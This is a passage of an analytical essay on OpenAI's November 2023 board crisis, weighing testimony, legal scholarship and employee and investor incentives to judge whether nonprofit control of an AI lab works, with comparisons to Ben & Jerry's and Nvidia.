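# OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis as evidence about nonprofit oversight of AI labs

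## What OpenAI's board could do, and what happened in November 2023

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still controls it. On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

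People who study how to govern AI companies have argued about the episode ever since, because OpenAI had made this board responsible for putting a public mission ahead of investors' returns. Some take the firing as proof that a nonprofit board had real power over a leading AI company, while others take Altman's return as proof that such power fails once employees and investors resist. Both sides agree on most of what happened, but the board's reasons are harder to establish, and some of the evidence became public only in 2026, in sworn testimony.

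### The structure in 2023

The OpenAI nonprofit had no shareholders, who in an ordinary company can vote directors out or sue them. Under its certificate of incorporation, only the directors could elect and remove one another, as Fried and Reiter (2026) note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Lawyers call this a self-perpetuating board. A charity's directors owe their duties to its purposes, and typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue over a breach, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

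Donations did not cover the cost of the research, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary, the capped-profit company, which could sell stakes to investors and pay staff partly in equity. Under the terms described in OpenAI (2019), the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, a published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict.

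OpenAI also warned investors in a notice that they could lose everything and would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". Its stated reason was that nobody could know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor, committing about $13 billion, much of it in cloud computing rather than cash. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, note that Microsoft had no seat on the board, which is unusual for a lead investor. Accounts of what Microsoft owned differ. Fried and Reiter give it 49% of the operating company, while Fan and Nguyen describe a right to up to half of the financial returns until Microsoft had recovered a certain part of its investment. Microsoft's licences did not extend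 to AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

OpenAI's governing documents gave the directors the legal power to hire and fire the chief executive and direct the whole business, and no investor could overrule them. The documents gave them much less practical power, meaning the ability to carry out a decision and sustain it when others resist. They did not require researchers, many of whom held valuable equity in OpenAI, to keep working there, or prevent Microsoft from offering those researchers jobs and computing power.

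### From the firing to the return

The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Outsiders had held five of eight seats in 2019 but held only half by 2023, so they needed an insider's vote for a majority. Sutskever joined all three of them in acting.

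At noon on Friday 17 November, the other directors, without Brockman, told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) then announced that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would serve as interim chief executive, and that Brockman would no longer chair the board but would keep his job at the company. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft heard the news about a minute before the public did.

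By Saturday 18 November, Microsoft and other investors, including the venture firm Thrive Capital, were pressing for Altman's return. OpenAI's senior managers also negotiated with the board to bring him back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission", according to *The New York Times*, as cited by Fried and Reiter. That was a defensible reading of the 2019 documents, but a very poor thing to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

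Journalists reported on Saturday 18 November that the board wanted Altman back. But on Sunday the directors appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, and Murati returned to her previous post. The directors wrote to employees that they stood by the firing as the only way to defend the mission.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that, after the firing, the remaining directors met Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said he was "not excited" by the idea. It had some basis in OpenAI's own commitments, though. In 2019 the company had said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would crowd out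 safety.

Microsoft made its own move that night. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. (Fried and Reiter date the announcement to 19 November, Fan and Nguyen to the 20th.)

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter saying that the directors lacked the competence to oversee the company. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of 700 employees had signed on 20 November. Fried and Reiter give 700 of 770 under the same date, probably because they used a later count, after more people had signed. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that day that he regretted his part in the firing.

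Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, and most accounts date his return to the 22nd. Brockman came back as president. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, although the employees had asked for every sitting director to leave. Two new directors joined him. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce whom the employees had requested by name, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the other seat. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

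### Why the board acted

The directors' public explanation on 17 November was two sentences long. They wrote that after a "deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered their work, and that they had lost confidence in him. They gave no example. Reporters often explained the decision as a conflict between cautious directors and a chief executive who wanted to move fast. Fried and Reiter rely on that early reporting when they write that concern about haste and safety was apparently part of the motive, though they allow that the directors may have had quite different reasons, including simply disliking Altman.

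The law firm WilmerHale conducted the one formal inquiry into the firing. A special committee of the new board hired the firm in December 2023, and it interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers. It found that the directors had the legal power to fire Altman because they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

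How much weight this deserves is debatable. OpenAI released a summary but not the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers distinguished concerns about safety from concerns about honesty. The board that commissioned the review also had a stake in the result, because it had to decide whether to keep Altman after the previous board had fired him.

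Still, one of those predecessors, Toner, backed up a good part of it in a May 2024 interview. She rejected the theory that some technical advance had frightened the directors. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports two of her examples. The directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. In October 2023, after Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, she said Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. The directors were already talking seriously about firing him by then. She said all four had concluded that they could not believe what he told them.

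The sworn evidence came in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner told the court much the same as she had told her interviewer. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behaviour and said senior staff had brought their own complaints to the board. She connected this to safety more directly than Toner did, saying that doubts about the board's oversight of the business were growing just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

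Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He testified that such conduct did not serve any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he explained his reversal by saying he signed the employees' letter to try to save the company from destruction. He did not say he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

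Murati's testimony is the hardest to use in support of either side. She said Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, and that he had at times deceived her. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, he once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release. Yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she describes pressing the directors for a fuller justification while the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

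Altman denied the charge. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings".

None of these witnesses is disinterested. Musk's lawyers wanted to discredit Altman, and Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies. But Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, which gave him a reason not to damage it. The core of the story is credible because it has barely changed. The directors complained of a lack of candour on the day of the firing, before anyone had sued over it, and WilmerHale, working for the board that took Altman back, concluded that their statement accurately described their reasons. None of the witnesses says that the directors acted to stop a particular model or research project.

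The accounts conflict on how careful the decision was. A year of concern and a 52-page document fit the "deliberative review process" described in the announcement, but WilmerHale found that the board made no full inquiry. Both can be true if the evidence built up slowly and the directors then decided in a rush. The conflict over safety is more serious. WilmerHale excluded safety concerns as a cause, while McCauley and Sutskever discussed Altman's conduct in the context of building AGI safely, and Murati described a false statement about a safety check. The best explanation seems to be that distrust drove the firing and that safety was a large part of why distrust mattered, because directors who oversee a dangerous technology depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about it. This is an inference, and a reader who completely trusts the WilmerHale summary would not need it.

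### What the motive changes

If safety was not the reason for the firing, the episode tested a board's power to remove a chief executive, and only indirectly its power to stop a dangerous project. None of these accounts describes the directors ordering a halt to a training run or a release, so employees' willingness to obey such an order was not tested. The employees who signed the letter were defending a leader they mostly wanted to keep, against directors who would not say in any detail what he had done. The episode offers little evidence about how employees would have reacted if the directors had shown them evidence that a specific model was unsafe. Some might have taken the board's side, or they might have resisted just as hard because a long halt could have reduced the value of their equity.

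The episode bears indirectly on the power to stop a project. A board enforces its instructions to a chief executive mainly through its power to dismiss them, so directors who cannot make a dismissal last will find it harder to insist on a halt. They also have to know that there is something to halt. McCauley testified that she had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors, but that the structure needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the directors informed. By November 2023, she said, the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman was telling them.

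## The case that nonprofit control worked

The most direct argument that nonprofit control worked is that the board used its power. Four directors decided they could not trust the chief executive of a company reportedly worth $80 billion, and they dismissed him without asking any investors.

People who say the structure worked may mean that the board had the power to fire Altman, that the directors used that power for the kind of reason the structure was meant to protect, or that what followed served OpenAI's mission. The evidence for the power is strong, the evidence about the reason is decent, and the evidence about the outcome is poor. Most of the journalists who explained the structure in November 2023 said only that the board had the power.

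### What the directors could do, and why they did it

An investor told Fortune (2023) that nobody had informed investors about Altman's firing. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2023) said OpenAI's "unique structure" made it possible for four directors to oust him. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* explained that the board answered to a mission and so did not need to give big investors a say. These accounts describe the board's power without endorsing it or settling whether the directors should have fired him.

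A second article in Fortune (2023) quoted Karen Brenner of New York University, who said that OpenAI's investors "don't technically have a lot to say" about governance but do in practice "because they provide the capital". The article noted that investors might be able to hold back future funding and that Microsoft could withhold computing power. It was published on 20 November, before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

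Altman at first treated the decision as final. In an early 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*), he recalled thinking on the Friday he was fired that "the board gets to do this". By that night he was talking to people about starting a new research effort, and it had not occurred to him that anyone might reverse the firing.

The directors were also on firm legal ground. Even Fried and Reiter, who think the arrangement is dangerous, find no legal duty that barred the directors from harming investors. They also doubt the crisis would have happened if people with money at stake had appointed the board. They mean this as a criticism, but a supporter of nonprofit control could cite it as a point in its favor, since OpenAI adopted the structure so that directors could act in ways that investors' appointees would not.

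It is harder to say whether the directors acted for the right kind of reason. They said that Altman had not been candid with them, and any board, nonprofit or not, can dismiss a chief executive for that. A nonprofit board differs in that it can put the mission first even if investors lose everything. On the Friday, though, the directors do not seem to have known that they were risking such losses. WilmerHale found that they had not expected to destabilise the company, and Altman said in the podcast that two of them phoned him on Saturday morning to say much the same.

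By Sunday the directors did know, and they still appointed Emmett Shear and told employees that the firing was the only way to defend the mission. The Sunday decision is therefore better evidence than the Friday one that they would put the mission ahead of investors' money. Sunday was also when they came closest to simultaneously defending their power, their reason for using it, and the result they then expected.

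Hardly anyone who supported the firing defends the result. In a May 2024 essay in *The Economist*, which Fried and Reiter cite, Toner and McCauley noted that senior safety-focused staff had left OpenAI since Altman's return. The essay's headline was that AI firms mustn't govern themselves. Altman and OpenAI's lawyers defend the outcome, and at the 2026 trial they described the nonprofit as one of the largest charities in the world, but they credit the people the directors tried to stop. Altman said on the podcast that he was glad the crisis had come relatively early because it had helped OpenAI build "some resilience", though he also said that at times that weekend he had expected it to be one of the worst things ever to happen for AI safety.

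### Altman's remark and his answer in court

On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo cross-examined Altman before a jury in Oakland about who had controlled OpenAI in 2023. Musk's side wanted to show that the nonprofit had become a shell. Another of his lawyers, Marc Toberoff, told reporters that the nonprofit had been "an illusion" from 2018 to 2024. OpenAI maintained that the nonprofit's board governed the business.

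Molo challenged that position by pressing Altman on his conditions for returning in 2023, which included removing the original board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman testified that he would go back only if the old board left and was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me".

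Molo also played a clip from the 2024 podcast in which the interviewer asked Altman whether he trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first. Altman answered that no one person should have total control over AGI and that "you want a robust governance system". As quoted in The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026), he then said that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure".

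Altman did not rebut the clip until OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned him again. He then said the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board.

The board chooses the chief executive, and Altman sits on the board, so Molo also asked Altman whether he would ever fire himself. "I have no current plans to do so," Altman said, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

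Altman's two statements are consistent. In 2024 he was talking about practical power, and in 2026 he was describing the legal steps, all of which the directors took. None legally required the consent of investors or employees. But the earlier remark deserves more weight as evidence because it went against his interest. Musk had already sued OpenAI when Altman made it, and an admission that the board could not make a firing last was bound to help Musk's case. The courtroom answer was accurate, but it was also convenient for Altman and did not address Molo's point.

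### Does a decision reversed under threat count as control?

A defender of the board can make a stronger case than Altman did by arguing that the directors took him back once they understood that this would best serve the mission. Directors who owe their loyalty to a mission have to consider whether an organisation will be left to pursue it. If nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, the charity would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while the same people continued the same research at a business with no such charity overseeing it.

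Sutskever and Murati both had serious doubts about Altman, yet both thought the company was close to collapse. Sutskever said he signed the employees' letter to save the company, but he did not withdraw his complaints about Altman. Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report. However, Murati was defending her own part in the affair, and nobody can know how many employees would have left.

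The old directors also had enough power left to get terms in return for giving way. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted for the firing, kept his seat on the new three-person board, and Altman was not on it. Larry Summers took another of the seats. Altman said in the podcast that the executives and the old directors had looked for new members whom both could accept, and that the old directors had suggested Summers.

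Other facts are hard to reconcile with the board changing its mind freely. On Sunday the directors called the firing the only path that would defend the mission, and by Tuesday they had agreed to reverse it. In between, they received a letter from most of the workforce threatening to quit, and none of the accounts shows them learning anything new about Altman's honesty. Altman told the jury that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", which suggests an immediate reversal, but in his podcast account two directors phoned to ask whether they could talk about his coming back. The board appointed someone else the following evening. Altman also made the old board's departure a condition of his return, and a board that reconsiders a dismissal on its merits does not normally have to resign.

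One test of the directors' control is whether the outcome would have changed if they alone had wanted something different. The directors influenced who would sit on the next board. By Tuesday, though, their wishes seem to have had very little effect on who would run OpenAI, because they believed they were choosing between Altman and a company with almost no staff. They kept some bargaining power, but it seems wrong to say that they still controlled the choice of chief executive. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped the board could make a dismissal last, but not much of one for anyone who claimed only that a nonprofit board could dismiss a chief executive without investors' consent.

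### The objection that the board did too much

Fried and Reiter, who attack the case for the board, worry that directors like OpenAI's may do too much, because they answer to nobody and nothing rewards them for getting the mission right. They call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social mission. Critics usually complain that these guardians will do too little, since they have no financial reason to pursue the mission and everyone around them wants growth. Fried and Reiter accept that this can also happen.

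Fried and Reiter's test is fair. Harm to investors would not prove that the arrangement had failed, because it exists to allow such harm. If the guardians hurt investors but advanced the mission, Fried and Reiter say, one could hold that the arrangement had worked as intended. It has clearly failed if the guardians hurt investors and also set back the mission as the guardians understood it, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

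By that standard, Fried and Reiter judge that OpenAI's arrangement failed. The firing nearly wiped out the investors. Altman stayed, and most of the directors left. The researchers with the strongest reputation for caution, who by the paper's account include Sutskever and Murati, eventually left too. Sutskever and Murati both started ventures that could compete with OpenAI. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe.

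The only earlier example they can find is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an 11-seat board on which nine independent directors would choose their own successors. These directors oversaw the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled the finances, the operations and the choice of chief executive. The two sides settled their disputes in private for two decades. Then in July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors had the company announce that it would not renew its agreement with its Israeli licensee, which also sold in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders.

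At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed in two countries. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value very quickly, though it also published disappointing results at about the same time. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked, an outcome the directors had helped bring about even though they had wanted to end those sales.

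The parallel is suggestive, but the two boards lost in different ways. Unilever beat the Ben & Jerry's directors largely by using legal powers it had kept for itself. OpenAI's investors had no such powers, and its directors fully controlled the business until its employees refused to go along. The Ben & Jerry's directors misjudged the limits of their legal power, while OpenAI's directors misjudged their practical power. Better contracts could prevent the first mistake, but it is much less clear what contract terms could prevent the second.

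Nor was the Ben & Jerry's board a complete failure by its own standards. The directors say that in 2008 they talked Unilever out of closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. When they sued over the sale of the Israeli business, they won a settlement in which Unilever promised to buy from Palestinian almond growers and to pay $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. Fried and Reiter see the settlement as directors using their power to hold up the company and extract money for favoured causes. The directors presumably saw it as part of their job. (Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes in the paper.)

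Fried and Reiter address an obvious objection to the paper, that charities and foundations control other large companies without such trouble. They consider the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in Hershey and relies on income from the company to run a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs money from the drug company to pay for medical research and other good works. Higher profits help both missions, so the people in charge rarely have to choose between profit and mission. OpenAI's mission, however, could require it to abandon a very profitable product. This distinction seems right, and it makes the long, calm histories of Hershey and Novo Nordisk weak evidence that nonprofit control will work at OpenAI.

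Fried and Reiter have very little to generalise from. They know of only three companies whose guardians have a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests, and at one of these, Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the guardians. They acknowledge that this leaves two cases. One of those ran without trouble for twenty years before it went wrong.

The finding about OpenAI is weaker than the phrase "double trouble" suggests. Its investors had a terrible weekend but did not lose their money, and Luciano-Adams gives a recent valuation of $852 billion. The harm to the mission depends on what the directors were trying to do. If they fired Altman to make OpenAI more cautious, the departure of cautious researchers was the opposite of what they wanted. If they fired him because he misled them, they still failed, but those departures are less relevant to that failure. Fried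 and Reiter answer that double trouble followed whatever the motive was. That does not quite work, because their own test is whether guardians defeated the mission as the guardians saw it. Murati is also an awkward example, since she had campaigned for Altman's return and stayed until late 2024.

Nobody knows what would have happened if the directors had not fired Altman. Some of the same researchers might have left anyway. The board was already getting weaker, since by Altman's account it had shrunk from nine members to six in about a year and could not agree on whom to add. Toner says Altman was also trying to remove her. If the directors had waited, they might have lost their majority without using it, in which case the failed firing harmed the mission less than it appears to have. Or they might have kept their seats, gathered better evidence and acted later with more support. Fried and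 Reiter do not claim to know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove, and say only that one can hope these guardians will do neither too little nor too much.

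## The case that employees and investors can overrule a nonprofit board

Only OpenAI's board could vote on whether to take Altman back, but the company could not replace its employees' labour or Microsoft's computing power. Many critics of nonprofit control conclude that any board in the same position would have reversed the firing. The main alternative explanation is that these four directors handled the firing badly, and that a better-prepared board might have been able to uphold it.

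### How the pressure worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, but employees of a private company cannot sell their shares freely, and OpenAI's staff had had few chances to sell. In November 2023 they were waiting for a tender offer, an arranged sale of employee shares to outside investors. The sale, to Thrive Capital, closed in February 2024. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the price valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

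Suppose an employee's shares were worth $1 million at the lower valuation. At the higher one they would be worth 80/29 times as much, or about $2.76 million, as long as OpenAI had not issued many new shares in between. That is a rise of 176%. (The chapter says "nearly 300%", apparently because the new value is 276% of the old one.)

The firing put this money at risk. According to the chapter, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. If the shares were worth nothing without the sale, each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of completing it was worth about $276,000 to the employee in the example, enough to matter even to someone who isn't especially greedy.

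Microsoft's offer to hire every employee made it much safer to threaten to leave. Leaving could still have cost employees a lot of money, because a mass departure might have made their OpenAI shares worthless, and they would have needed Microsoft to make up the loss. For many employees, the best financial outcome was to threaten to leave, get Altman back and then sell their shares. Some of the threat may therefore have been a bluff, but the directors could not tell how much, and they would lose the company if they guessed wrong.

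Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its server access. Nadella does not appear to have threatened this, and he had reasons not to, since Microsoft's share price fell on the news of the firing. Even so, everyone involved knew that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's servers.

The charity had few resources of its own. It reported only about $19 million in assets for 2022, and its staff had moved to the for-profit side years earlier. If nearly all of the company's employees had left, the directors would still have controlled it, but the charity could not have paid for replacements out of its own funds.

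At the 2026 trial Nadella denied that he had demanded Altman's return. According to ABC7 News, he testified that Microsoft wanted to stabilise OpenAI, asked the board for clarity, and made contingency plans to hire Altman and other staff. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said Nadella had been "instrumental" in the reinstatement and in choosing the new board. Musk was suing Microsoft, alleging that it had helped OpenAI breach its charitable trust, so Nadella had good reason to play down his influence and Toberoff to exaggerate it. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the job offers would have put enormous pressure on the directors even if Nadella sincerely regarded them as a contingency plan and never demanded anything.

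### Amoral drift and superstakeholders

The professors Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. They imagine a company that gives up some profit to pollute less. A bidder offers shareholders a higher price because it plans to stop doing so. Many shareholders would prefer the company to keep pollution down, but each holds too few shares to affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell. Managers who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and make the change themselves. Directors also tend to believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a duty to maximise the value of the shares.

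One of the protections Hart and Zingales discuss is a board like a charitable foundation's, which is close to what OpenAI had. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI used it to guard against the wrong people. It should have worried about "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for employees or suppliers who hold large profit stakes and whom the company cannot do without. Instead, OpenAI weakened its shareholders and then gave equity to the groups with the most leverage over it. An ordinary investor who disliked the firing could do little except complain or refuse to invest again. OpenAI's researchers and Microsoft wanted profits just as much, and they could also stop the company's work.

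Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, said in a 2024 interview that of course the employees wanted Altman back, because they all had an interest in the for-profit business. She added that not many people were standing up for the nonprofit.

Hart and Zingales's point about small shareholders also seems to apply to the employees' letter. One signature among 700 would hardly change the result, so an employee with doubts about Altman could sign without feeling responsible for forcing out the board.

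The superstakeholder argument explains the imbalance of power well but is less convincing about what the employees wanted. The chapter says that staff who hold equity favour risky and profitable strategies, while staff who live on a salary prefer a stable employer. But the firing threatened the company's survival, so employees without shares would also have had reason to oppose it. The argument would fit better if the directors had tried to give up some profit for safety at a company that was sure to survive. The chapter acknowledges that its account of the crisis is speculative.

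The same problem affects the remedies it considers. One is to award employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. Another is to issue bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps to its mission, and to pay staff with the proceeds instead of equity. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that some harms appear only after employees have received their shares, and that few investors would buy such bonds. Even if the schemes had worked, employees would still have had reason to fear losing their jobs in November 2023.

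### What critics of self-regulation concluded

In a 2024 essay in *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley concluded from their own defeat that self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives, and that AI companies therefore need outside regulation. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they stood by the firing and saw Altman's return to the board as a bad sign. They also accused him of fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder.

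Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two directors who had joined after the crisis, replied in the same magazine. They rejected the account of events and pointed to the WilmerHale review, which they had commissioned, but they agreed that AI requires effective regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the reply attacked a strawman, because the old board had complained about a lack of candour and had never claimed that an immediate safety problem prompted the firing.

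Marcus is right about what the board said in 2023. After stepping down that year, Toner wrote on X that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023). This makes the essay's lesson harder to draw, because a dismissal over candour was not a direct contest between safety and profit. Taylor and Summers's reply would have been stronger if they had made this argument.

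Critics outside the company had reached a similar view within a week of Altman's return. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, called meaningful self-regulation through "clever corporate forms" a chimera. They see no credible way for an AI company to commit to moving slowly, because commercial pressure comes from inside the company as well as from the market. They cite the precedent of cybersecurity, where the US government relied on voluntary frameworks for decades before calling for software makers to take more responsibility.

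Lostri and colleagues also note that the firing nearly sent Altman to a company with fewer checks on him, which is true whatever the directors' motives were. Other parts of their article are less convincing now. They describe the firing as a fight between cautious and commercial factions, and they suggest that a research breakthrough known as Q* may have helped cause it. Toner has since rejected the idea that a technical advance frightened the board.

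### Reasons to sign other than money

Many employees had worked for Altman for years, and the directors would not tell them what he had done wrong. People in that position might well side with the leader they know, even if they own no shares. Some employees may also have signed the letter because everyone around them was signing.

Lostri and colleagues call the number of signatures remarkable, given that many of OpenAI's more cautious employees had already left for Anthropic. Those departures should make the number less surprising, because the people who stayed were presumably more comfortable with Altman's approach.

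Murati and Sutskever are the hardest signatories to explain by money or loyalty alone. Murati had raised concerns about Altman's management with the directors and was then the first to sign, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Sutskever signed after personally telling Altman that he was fired. "I didn't want it to be destroyed," he told the court in 2026, according to ABC7 News. His stake was large enough that money can't be ruled out as a motive, but he also testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI.

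Murati has since argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). Her role in undoing one such check in 2023 is easier to reconcile with this argument if she believed at the time that the board was using its power so badly that the company would not survive.

Employees' reasons for threatening to leave affect what the directors could have done about it, even though the loss of staff would have been the same. If money was the main concern, the directors could have waited for the tender offer to close before removing Altman. If employees distrusted an unexplained decision, evidence might have persuaded some of them. Personal loyalty to Altman would have been much harder to overcome in a few days.

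### How far the directors were to blame

The directors made it easy for people to oppose them. They published no example of Altman's dishonesty, although they had a 52-page document of accusations. Toner's post on X came only after she had lost her seat. They gave Microsoft about a minute's notice. Sutskever himself described the situation in court as a "Hail Mary".

The directors' worst mistake may have been choosing Murati as interim chief executive. She was soon working to bring Altman back, and within two days they had replaced her. 凤凰网 reports Toner's testimony that Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out, without realising that she was the one who would decide it. Toner was commenting on Murati, but the remark also reflects on the directors, because their plan depended on Murati and they had not made sure of her support.

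The directors also had time to build a better case. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but Toner has made the same complaint. In the year between the launch and the firing, the directors could have hired lawyers to investigate, heard Altman's side and agreed on a successor.

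Preparing was also risky because every extra person who knew about the plan could have warned Altman, and Toner says he was already trying to get her off the board. The directors may also have kept quiet to protect executives who had complained in confidence, though that is a guess.

A fuller public explanation probably would not have been enough by that Monday. Murati and Sutskever knew more about the complaints than almost anyone, and both signed the letter once the company seemed close to collapse. Murati had made some of the complaints herself, but she evidently did not think what she knew was enough to justify the firing, since she pressed the directors for more.

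None of this shows that careful preparation would have failed, because preparation might have prevented the crisis. Murati's statement in June 2026 that the company would probably have fallen apart without her intervention does not show this either, because she was describing a company already in crisis. As interim chief executive, she also had some influence over whether people stayed. If she had backed the directors on the Friday, some of the staff might have followed her.

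The leverage of staff and Microsoft probably explains why the board could be defeated, and the directors' own mistakes help explain why it lost in five days. A better-prepared board would have had a real chance of winning, but it would still have needed most of the researchers to stay.

### Whether it mattered that OpenAI was a nonprofit

Boards of ordinary companies also take back chief executives they have pushed out. The chipmaker Nvidia did so in November 2026. It is a listed company with a single class of shares (Henriques 2026, *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance*), so its founder, Jensen Huang, had no special votes to protect him.

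Huang resigned under pressure from the board on 11 November. *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (Tian, 2026) reports that on the 17th the chair, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to reinstate him, and that the next day Jones told employees the directors had acted over personal conduct and a "lack of candor". On the 23rd the same directors voted unanimously to bring him back. Nvidia announced that they were now satisfied about his candour, although a committee of independent directors was still investigating.

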